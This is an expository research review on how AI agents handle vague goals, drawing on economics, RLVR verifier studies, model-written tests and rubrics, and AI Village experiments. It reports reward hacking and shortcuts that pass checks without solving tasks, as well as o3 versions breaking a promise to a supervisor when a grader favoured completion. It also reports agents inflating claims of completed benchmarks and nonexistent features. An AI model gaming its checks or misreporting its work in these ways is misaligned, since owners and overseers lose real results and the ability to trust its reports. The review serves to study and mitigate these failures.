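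These results are about judging progress rather than choosing a target, and they come from a draft by two independent researchers who tested one agent. The study also includes an observation about choice, from the commercial system that prompted it. Over six weeks, an agent in that system kept producing analysis and approving it while real-world outcomes stagnated. When the researchers had an outside program judge each round by real-world outcomes instead, the agent's behaviour reversed. This roughly matches the prediction for measurability bias in the last row of the table. But the outside program also rejected rounds that had achieved nothing and made the agent read the rejection, so the agent might have changed course because it was told to.

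There are still few controlled studies of vague instructions. *Read and Ignore* (2026) proposes a benchmark of such instructions, such as "have a look at the proposals", and compares the agent to a caseworker in a public office. Both have to use discretion when the rules don't cover a case, but the caseworker has professional norms, local knowledge and someone to answer to.

### How one measured task crowds out another

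Even an unbiased agent can neglect what its principal values. Once it has adopted a success criterion that covers only part of the goal, effort spent on the rest no longer counts toward success. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked this out for human employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

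Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer is that pay does two jobs at once. It encourages effort, and it steers effort between tasks. If a worker's time is limited, a reward for the measured task is in effect a penalty on the unmeasured one. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, with a second task that nobody can measure, their formula for the best reward per unit of measured effort comes down to

reward = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *d* × *B*<sub>2</sub>

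where *B*<sub>1</sub> is the value of one more unit of effort on the measured task, *B*<sub>2</sub> is the same for the unmeasured task, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the tasks don't compete, *d* is zero and the employer should reward the measured task at its full value. If they compete strongly, the best reward can be zero or even negative, although the measured task is useful in itself.

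They also prove a result about a builder renovating a home, where timely completion is easy to measure but care and helpful advice are not. If the job is worth nothing without some care, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, because any such bonus leads the builder to put all effort into speed. This holds even if timeliness is measured perfectly.

To see how large the effect is for the newsletter, suppose the agent has 100 hours to spend on running prize draws or improving the issues.

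| | Prize draws | Better issues |
|---|---|---|
| New subscribers per hour | 20 | 4 |
| Share of them who become regular readers | 2% | 50% |
| New subscribers from 100 hours | 2,000 | 400 |
| New regular readers from 100 hours | 40 | 200 |

An hour spent on prize draws gains five times as many subscribers as an hour spent on better issues, but only a fifth as many regular readers. Each hour the agent moves from the issues to the draws gains 16 subscribers and loses 1.6 regular readers. No mixture of the two is best on both measures, so an agent told to maximise subscribers will spend all 100 hours on draws, and an agent told to maximise regular readers will spend none on them.

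Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the same answer. An hour of prize draws produces 0.4 regular readers (*B*<sub>1</sub>) and displaces one hour (*d*) that would have produced 2 (*B*<sub>2</sub>). The best reward for an hour of prize draws is therefore minus 1.6 readers, which means the owner should discourage them.

A target with a stopping point helps only if the agent uses the time it has left. To take the list from 2,000 to 3,000 subscribers, the agent could spend 50 hours on draws, gain 20 regular readers and report success. If it instead spent 37.5 hours on draws and 62.5 on the issues, it would report the same subscriber count to the owner but gain 140 regular readers.

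The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure. If more than 10 per cent of the people who signed up for a prize became regular readers, prize draws would win on both measures and the subscriber count would be a good target. The agent can't know this share at the start and may need weeks of reading data to estimate it, whereas it can count new subscribers within the hour. It could therefore choose prize draws in good faith because it overestimated the share. Tekofsky reports that in the AI Village's newsletter experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's Substack blog gained 98 subscribers in a week. That count doesn't show how many of them kept reading, and viewers of the project often served as the blog's audience.

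The comparison between agents and employees is imperfect because a language model draws no wage and doesn't tire, so it has no exact equivalent of the cost of effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. But it has a limited number of steps, and its success criterion influences how it uses them, much as a bonus would. A fixed wage works in the model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do some work and divide it as the employer asks. An owner who sets no numerical target relies on her agent to behave similarly.

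Their other remedies carry over more directly. An employer who can't measure an important task can restrict the activities that compete with it, and the owner could likewise forbid prize draws. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. The owner could have one agent handle the sign-up forms, with a target for completed registrations, and another edit the issues, with no subscriber target. The editing agent would have no target to pursue at the expense of the issues' quality, but the owner would have to read the issues to judge whether they had improved.

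## Whether training on checkable rewards makes agents favour checkable targets

Agents may favour countable targets because much of their training now uses tasks that a program can check. A model that has practised satisfying such checks might look for something checkable when a person asks it to "grow our newsletter". There is good evidence that models learn to exploit the checks they train on, but researchers have hardly studied whether the same models then choose checkable targets for themselves.

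### One update, step by step

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer first collects tasks with a verifier for each. According to Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the verifier usually compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. (Developers can also use scores on a rubric as the reward, as in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026).) A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, then repeats four steps:

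1. The model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software calculates each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

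Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming task and three pass. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

advantage of a pass = (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29

advantage of a failure = (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

Suppose one of the three passing programs doesn't solve the problem and just returns the answers the tests check for. Its advantage is also +1.29, so the update reinforces the shortcut as strongly as it reinforces each real solution.

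On a harder task, the shortcut might be the only attempt that passes, which lowers the average to 0.125 and raises the shortcut's advantage to about +2.65. If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happened in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), where a model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. When the verifier checked only whether the model named the right decision, the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

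### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of a shortcut that spreads through training. They gave models facts about a set of trains, such as the colours of their cars, and told them which trains were heading east and which west. The models had to write a short logical rule that explained the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier for this task checks whether the rule sorts the trains correctly, so a model can pass without finding any rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name.

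To detect this, Helff and colleagues changed the names of the trains and cars and ran the same answer through the verifier again. A rule about red cars still passes, but a list that mentions "train0" fails because no train has that name any more. They call this *isomorphic perturbation testing* and counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the old names but failed with the new ones. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty.

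| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumably | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes, for longer than Olmo 3 | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3, 32B and 7B | Yes | 0 | 0–2% |
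| Eight others, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral 3 | No, or presumably not | 0 | 0–14% |

Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others looked like rules but named particular cars, which makes them harder to spot. Shortcuts became more common as the tasks got harder and as GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort increased. Being unable to solve the tasks doesn't alone explain the shortcuts, since several models without RLVR solved almost none of the hardest tasks and still took no shortcuts.

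Helff and colleagues conclude from this pattern that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but the comparison supports only a weaker claim. Three quarters of the shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano, and the researchers had to presume that OpenAI used RLVR because it has not published how it trained its models. Both sizes of Olmo 3 took no shortcuts, although their published training included RLVR. The Ministral models wrote a valid logical expression only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass, with or without a shortcut.

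The training experiment is stronger evidence. It used two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, trained identically for about 500 steps except that one copy's verifier used the original names and the other's used the changed names. With the original names, reward and true performance rose together until about step 250. Reward then kept rising while true performance levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the changed names, the gap stayed near zero.

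The result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a faulty verifier can produce shortcuts. It is also evidence against blaming checkable rewards in general, because a program checked both copies' answers and the copy with the better check learned no shortcut.

### Does training create shortcuts or select them?

RLVR can make a shortcut more common without teaching the model anything new. In the group of eight attempts above, two were honest passes and one was a shortcut. If training only removed the failures, shortcuts would rise from an eighth to a third of all attempts, but their share of the passing attempts would stay the same. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) call this the filter account in *Wrong the Same Way*. In theory, it holds exactly when the training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model and runs to its optimum.

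Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found results that fit the filter account in an experiment with a preregistered main analysis. He trained copies of a small coding model on 250 basic Python problems. Half of the copies earned rewards from the problems' original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. The other half earned rewards from about a hundred tests per problem.

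After 400 steps, the copies with stricter tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new problems, and the preregistered analysis put the upper limit of their advantage at 0.75 points, even though the weak tests had inflated the other copies' rewards by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strict ones, and judged that nearly half contained real bugs. Such programs were as common in the first few steps as later on, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. In his interpretation, training selected errors that the model already made, but he limits the claim to small models and short training runs.

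Use of the shortcut rose sharply in one experiment and stayed flat in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether the same wrong answer passes on many tasks. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of accepted answers. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced that share to 2.5 per cent. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share ended at 16 per cent on average.

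Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, each problem that accepts an answer makes that answer more likely on all of them, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. The ten runs averaged 16 per cent but ended anywhere between 2 and 56 per cent. With larger training steps, all ten ended above where they started, but larger steps could also amplify wrong answers that passed on only one problem. The more dependable finding is that sharing parameters made wrong answers more common than they would otherwise have been.

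The explanation fits the two larger experiments, since listing the trains passes on every train puzzle, while a particular buggy program usually passes on only one Python problem. It may also matter for vague goals. The most widely useful habit a model could learn from RLVR is to find out what the checking program tests and focus on that, because this helps on nearly every training task. If habits spread the way shared wrong answers do, RLVR should strengthen this one, though that extrapolates a long way from multiplication.

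### When a program checks only half of the request

The newsletter owner's request has one part that is easy to check and one that isn't. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with the same structure, each combining a request, such as a question to answer, with a constraint that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one of these questions without a constraint, it gave an explanation that other models rated 9.33 out of 10. With the constraint about numbers added, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the verifier but scored 2 for quality.

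Yoon and colleagues then trained five configurations of small models, rewarding them only for meeting the constraints. On average, the score for meeting constraints rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, while the quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. In all three pairs of public Olmo 3 models they compared, the version with RLVR also met more constraints and gave worse answers than the version before it.

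Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees predicts this outcome when two tasks compete and pay depends on one of them. The outcome is also the closest these experiments come to showing measurability bias, because the models were given both goals and training moved them towards the checkable one. But the constraint was already in the prompt, so the models didn't have to come up with it.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that models can also satisfy a check by adding unnecessary material. One of their verifiers tested whether the facts a model cited were enough to justify the security policy's decision. Citing every available fact always passes that test. During training, the reward reached 0.94 out of 1, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. One explanation from late in training cited eight facts when the decision depended on only three. A copy of the model trained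 on an exact measure of quality improved to about 0.87. Some imperfect verifiers did no damage, and training on a language model's judgements worked about as well as training on the exact measure.

### Rewards for what the verifier misses

The simplest remedy is a better verifier, as in the experiments with renamed trains and stricter Python tests. Yoon and colleagues propose another remedy for cases where no program can check the missing part. Their method, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate how natural an answer is as a response to the request alone. Before training, they record this estimate for two of the original model's answers, one written with the constraint and one without it. During training, an answer that meets at least part of the constraint earns a small bonus if its estimate falls between those two values. If its estimate falls below both, it gets only its ordinary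 reward.

An answer above the range earns nothing. This limit is needed because the estimate is itself a proxy. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded natural-sounding answers, the models produced repetitive phrases that scored well but had little content. With the limit in place, average quality stayed at about 4.6 and the score for meeting constraints rose to 35, but this gain was less than half of what the ordinary reward had produced.

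Developers also need to detect the problem, and Moya and colleagues prove that they can't do so from the training records alone. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 37.5 to 80 per cent, while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from a third to three quarters. The average reward has more than doubled, but the share of attempts that are correct has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The records would be the same if every passing answer were correct, because the verifier would have given the same verdicts. Moya and colleagues therefore audit some of the accepted answers for correctness and use the results to adjust the training. In their experiment with a language model, correctness had been falling as the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the fall.

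These remedies all improve how a model pursues a target that someone else has set, but none rewards it for choosing a good target.

### From exploiting a check to choosing a target

In every training experiment above, the developer chose the verifier, but an agent told to "grow our newsletter" isn't given one. An agent that is good at exploiting a check may still have no preference for checkable goals. An agent can also choose subscriber numbers as its target and then pursue them honestly.

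RLVR could explain an agent's choice of a checkable target only if the model had learned a general habit of working out what a grader rewards. The model would also have to apply that habit when nobody has mentioned a grader, and assume that the grader counts things.

The evidence for the general habit is fairly good. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only with a certain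 editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In separate tests on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on. How they handled conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later versions were not just more obedient to everyone. Højmark and colleagues had no version of o3 trained for equally long without this kind of reward, but they tested several other explanations for the trend and found none adequate.

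These models still learned from the documents what the grader would reward. There is some evidence that models think about graders even without such documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, which found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. However, a grader did exist in these episodes, since they were part of training.

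It is much less clear that an imagined grader would count things. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks, arguing that it teaches models to appear successful. A model trained this way might write the newsletter owner an impressive account of her progress with no numbers in it. Both theories predict misleading reports, but only a preference for checkable targets predicts that the agent will choose subscriber numbers as its goal.

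*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that learned exploits transfer to other tasks in "structured but limited ways", and that they can pass from one model to another trained on its outputs. This makes it hard to compare released models by training method, because a model that never went through RLVR may have been trained on the outputs of one that did.

No published study appears to have trained matching models with and without checkable rewards and then compared the targets they choose when given a vague instruction. Molinaro and colleagues let models choose their own goals in a potion game, but they did not compare training methods.

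### Other reasons to choose a number

Even if RLVR has some effect, an agent's preference for numbers could come from at least three other places.

Agents may also favour checkable targets because of the text that models learn from before any reinforcement learning, which includes a lot of business writing about performance indicators. A model could suggest "reach 3,000 subscribers" because people write that sort of thing. Researchers should therefore test the starting model too, because in Zhang's experiment it already made the errors that RLVR went on to reward.

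Another is the wording of the agent's instructions. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* describes a coding task in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a chart appear in under 150 milliseconds. A test script also checked that the chart still looked the same, but the instructions did not state this requirement. In one run, the model got the time down to 143 milliseconds with a change that left only 7.7 per cent of the output matching the original. It reasoned that nobody had explicitly asked for matching output, and submitted the work as a success. This kind of behaviour occurred in 2 of 77 runs. Because the 150-millisecond target came from the instructions, the case is better evidence that a stated figure can lead a model to disregard an unstated condition than that models prefer figures.

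Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid solutions and exploitable bugs in the files that came with word games and puzzles. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models they tested, but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference.

The harness can also steer the agent. In the commercial system that Park and Choi describe, the harness made the agent start each round by reading a record of real-world results and counting how many days they had been flat. After too many flat days, it rejected any round that produced only analysis. It accepted a live means of attracting users, a product improvement that outside personas had verified, or a decision passed upwards. An agent in such a harness would pay close attention to numbers however it had been trained.

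### An experiment to separate the causes

A researcher could make four copies of one model and leave the first unchanged. The second would train on a set of tasks using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The third would train on the same tasks, with rewards from people who judge each result as a whole. The fourth would learn by imitating good solutions, without rewards. The researcher should use good verifiers, since otherwise the second copy might learn to exploit their flaws.

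Each copy would then run a simulated newsletter whose owner says she wants it to grow and mentions that she cares most about people reading it. The agent would have a tool that counts subscribers in half of the runs and regular readers in the other half. It would learn about the other quantity from written comments that are equally informative but harder to turn into a number. An agent that follows the owner's wishes should aim for regular readers in both cases, while an agent biased towards checkable targets should aim for whichever quantity its tool counts.

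Suppose the untouched copy chooses subscribers in 55 per cent of runs when it can count subscribers, and in 45 per cent when it can count readers. Changing what it can count shifts its choice by 10 percentage points. If the figures for the RLVR copy are 75 and 40 per cent, the shift is 35 points, and training accounts for 25 of them. The researcher could repeat the test with different system prompts and harnesses, and with starting models trained on more or less business writing.

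| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The untouched copy already follows the counter, and more so after reading more business writing | Text from before reinforcement learning |
| Copies follow the counter only when the system prompt mentions growth metrics | System prompt |
| Copies follow the counter only when the harness demands evidence of progress | Harness |
| The shift grows after RLVR but not after the other kinds of training | Checkable rewards |
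| The shift grows equally after RLVR and after rewards from people | Training on rewards in general |

More than one of these could be true at once, so the researcher should vary them in combination. The researcher should also rule out an innocent explanation, which is that RLVR might make an agent better at using feedback, and a counter is useful feedback. The simulator records how many people really read the newsletter, so the researcher can check whether following the counter loses the owner readers.

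The experiment would need roughly 800 runs in each condition to reliably detect a 10-point change in the shift. The researcher would also have to train several copies of each kind, because training runs with the same settings can end very differently, as the multiplication experiment showed.

Researchers could run a version of this experiment now without training any models. The Olmo 3 models are public in versions from before and after RLVR, so a researcher could give each version the newsletter task and swap the counters. This would show whether the preference for countable targets grows during RLVR, as it should if this theory is right, but it would not separate the effect of checkable rewards from that of other kinds of reward training.

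## When the agent writes its own tests and scoring rubrics

When a vague instruction comes without a verifier, an agent can write its own checks. It writes tests for code, and a rubric for prose, plans and other work that a program can't easily check. These turn the instruction into a list of conditions that the agent can work through without asking anyone. But the agent bases both the conditions and the work on the same reading of the instruction, so if that reading is wrong, the work can still pass every check.

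### How the two procedures work

A *test* is a short program that runs part of a larger program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The line that states the expected result is an *assertion*. An agent working test-first reads the instruction, writes tests for what it thinks the code should do, then writes the code and changes it until all the tests pass. Agents can also write the code first and test it afterwards.

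An agent using a rubric lists its criteria, writes a draft, scores it and revises the parts that lost points. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical format, in which each criterion is either met or not and has a weight of 5 if critical, 3 if major and 1 if minor.

score = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose the newsletter agent writes a rubric for the next issue. It rates an invitation to subscribe as critical, a clear headline as major and a length under 800 words as minor. A short draft with a good headline scores 4 out of 9, or 44 per cent. The agent adds a subscription box, which earns the other 5 points, and the score rises to 100 per cent. If the owner wanted more regular readers, the higher score doesn't reflect a real improvement, because the agent based the weights on its own interpretation of "grow".

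### One misreading, two matching mistakes

The same thing can happen with a much more precise instruction. Suppose the owner says, "Remove people who haven't opened the last three issues." She means people who opened none of them. The agent takes her to mean anyone who didn't open all three, and writes this function and test:

```
def should_remove(opened):   # issues opened, out of the last three
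    return opened < 3

assert should_remove(2) == True
```

The function removes anyone who opened fewer than three issues. The agent's test checks that the function removes a reader who opened two, and the test passes. A regular reader who skipped an issue while on holiday is now off the list. The correct function would remove only people who opened no issues, so it would fail the agent's test. If someone later corrects the function, the failing test may lead the agent to change it back.

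A check can also be bad without being wrong:

| Check | Misread program | Correct program | Problem with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It removes a reader who opened two issues | Passes | Fails | Wrong: it demands the mistake |
| It removes a reader who opened none | Passes | Passes | Too weak: it can't tell the programs apart |
| It finishes within a second | Passes | Passes | Irrelevant: speed has no bearing on who should stay |

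*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies failures in tests that models wrote to reproduce known bugs, and finds all three problems. In 31 cases the test checked for the wrong output, in 46 it didn't create the conditions that trigger the bug, and in 7 it never reached the faulty code.

Common measures of test quality can miss wrong expectations. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 model-written tests, of which 72 per cent were usable and 623 failed because they expected the wrong result. *Coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't reveal such errors because it doesn't measure whether the expected results are right. These errors came to light because the tests conflicted with existing code. If an agent writes both the code and the tests from the same misreading, the tests will pass despite the error.

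A weak check can miss a mistake and then pass a bad fix. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes asking an agent to add a feature to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. An access token was optional in the existing code, but the agent made it mandatory in the new functions. The code compiled, so the mistake surfaced only in the next step, when there was no token to supply. The agent then supplied an empty piece of text as the token, which also compiled but introduced a second way to represent a missing token that the rest of the program didn't use. Doernenburg, who calls the case an anecdote, caught it because he knew what the optional token was for.

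### Whether an agent's own tests help

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which agents tried to fix reported issues in open-source Python projects. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues with its own tests for deciding whether a fix works.

In the first 3,000 runs, six models could write tests but did not have to. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4 per cent of the issues and solved 71.8 per cent. Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6 per cent and solved 63.4 per cent. The models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues reran four of the six on the same issues with a changed prompt.

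| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in issues solved is statistically significant. But both models that had to stop writing tests did slightly worse, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that the tests are useless. They ran each condition only once per issue. The agents could still use the tests the projects' human developers had written, so the experiment measures what an agent's new tests add to those, whereas a newsletter owner's vague request comes with no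 tests.

The effect may have been small partly because the test files mostly printed values instead of checking them. In the runs where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests and solved the issue, its files contained on average about 5 assertions and 20 print statements. Printing a value helps an agent see what a program does, but the agent still has to judge whether the value is right.

Another reason is that agents repeat their errors. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write ten solutions each to programming problems from three benchmarks. For each problem, they chose the hardest fault among solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, excluding any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14 per cent of these faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests it wrote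 before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not appear to help.

Because Konstantinou and colleagues chose subtle faults, an agent would probably catch more than 14 per cent of its mistakes in ordinary work. The gap between the two figures is more useful because it shows that seeing the faulty code makes the tests worse. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same effect. When models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98 per cent of them failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Reasoning models tended to write more tests in which the buggy behaviour counted as correct, so stronger reasoning may not solve the problem.

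### How well models write rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write good criteria. Models had to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. People had already judged the pairs, and annotators had written a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Random guessing would match the human judgement half the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
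|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The models could apply a good rubric fairly well but could not write one. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap. The models' own rubrics would probably do better on typical work, because the pairs were unusually hard: Zhang and colleagues favoured cases where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

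The model-written rubrics contained 26 to 54 per cent of the criteria in the human ones, depending on the method. More than half of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these extra criteria hallucinations, which is too strong, because a criterion can be sensible even if it isn't among the five or so in the human rubric. But some were plainly irrelevant. For one programming request, the model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned.

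Another request, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded an answer that pointed this out and asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3 per cent. An agent using such a rubric would lose points for asking the newsletter owner what she meant by "grow". The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which model-written rubrics favour surface features such as length and format and neglect whether the task is feasible.

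Tkachenko and colleagues compared model-written rubrics with rubrics written by experts in fields such as finance, law and health. They used each set to rank answers from eight models and measured how well the rankings matched, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single draft averaged 0.36. An agent running on the same model, free to build its rubric in any way, averaged 0.32. The researchers' procedure, which generates several drafts and revises the best one twice, reached 0.43.

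Rubrics written by two experts wouldn't match perfectly either, so a score of 1 is not a realistic target. The experts' work also had flaws, and Tkachenko and colleagues left out one set of chemistry tasks partly because its criteria were vague. Even so, they recommend that experts always review the rubrics their procedure produces.

### Marking one's own work

An agent that scores its own draft may also be too generous. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria with definite answers. They asked twelve models to judge whether programs passed each of 5,685 tests from a programming benchmark. For tests that a program had actually failed, they compared how often a model wrongly passed its own program with how often it wrongly passed programs by unrelated models.

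GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake about its own programs as about other models' programs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and two of the twelve judges had ratios slightly below 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, so its ratio may be high partly because it was rarely wrong about other models' programs. On simpler criteria, such as whether a text avoids commas, most ratios were close to 1 and two were significantly above it.

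GPT-5 could produce these results without recognising its own work and favouring it. If its program fails a test because it misunderstood the problem, it may misunderstand the problem again when it judges the program. Pombal and colleagues account for the difficulty of the tasks, but that wouldn't correct for a misunderstanding peculiar to one model. Under either explanation, someone relying on the agent's score would overestimate the quality of its work.

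Subjective criteria also allowed lenient grading. On a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, GPT-5 scored its own performance about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

### Fifty benchmarks in the AI Village

In July 2025, the AI Village organisers asked their agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit and test themselves on it. The agents therefore had to define success, do the work and score it.

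According to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, the agents spent roughly the first two weeks writing task descriptions, scoring rubrics and systems of categories. An organiser then told them that they had spent almost all their time on documents and that he would love to see them "doing stuff".

Claude Opus 4 responded by building prototypes in about 25 minutes each. Ten days later it had reported 50 completed benchmarks. AI Digest's profile of the agent, *Claude Opus 4*, gives a final count of 52, with what the agent called a "100% success rate". Meanwhile, o3 spent days scrolling through the scoresheet's version history to recover one deleted row.

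Tekofsky reports that the organisers later concluded Opus 4 had done only a fraction of the work it claimed, but gives no exact number. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes some of the supposedly completed benchmarks. Opus 4 wrote documents describing work instead of doing it, and built interfaces with no working functions. It made only a token attempt to test one of them, gave up, and reported success along with features that didn't exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot.

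Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the account of the goal and the profile, and largely accepted the count in both. It belongs to the same family as Opus 4, which might explain this, but it may simply have relied on what the agents had written about themselves.

The agents, all now old models, wrote rubrics before starting the tasks, but this was not enough to prevent an inflated count.

### Making the checks more independent

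The rise in detected faults from 14 to 25 per cent suggests that writing the checks before the work still helps. An agent that has already written the code could try to get the same benefit by writing the tests in a new conversation that contains only the owner's instruction. This keeps the faulty code from influencing the tests, but the model can still misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

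A different model could write the tests or grade the work, since it may interpret the goal differently. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced leniency without losing accuracy, though it didn't remove the bias. The benefit came mainly from including accurate judges and less from mixing families. Many judges were also lenient towards models from their own family, so a smaller model from the same family makes a poor independent check.

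Models from different companies can still make the same assumptions. In the AI Village, o3 and two Claude models came up with nearly identical benchmark frameworks and gave them the same name, apparently independently. When two models do disagree, the agent can use the disagreement to decide what to ask the owner. For example, if a second model writes a test that keeps the reader who opened two issues, the agent can ask the owner whether to keep that reader.

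Programmers can find weak tests by breaking the code on purpose, a technique called *mutation testing*. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they cannot detect that change. In the newsletter example, the tool could change `opened < 3` to `opened < 4`, which would make the program remove every reader on the list. The agent's only test would still pass, so the agent would know to add a test checking that a reader who opened all three issues stays on the list.

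Mutation testing won't reveal that the original test is wrong. The correct function fails that test, so the tool would count it as another broken version that the tests had caught. Coverage has a similar limitation. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was a reasonable guide to how well tests find bugs when models wrote the tests from correct code, but not when the code was buggy.

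Rubrics can be tested in much the same way. In Tkachenko and colleagues' procedure, a model writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might miss. A reviewer that sees only the task and the answer lists the answer's defects, and another step adds criteria for any the rubric doesn't cover. This produced the largest single gain in the first round of revision, raising agreement with the experts from 0.36 to 0.39.

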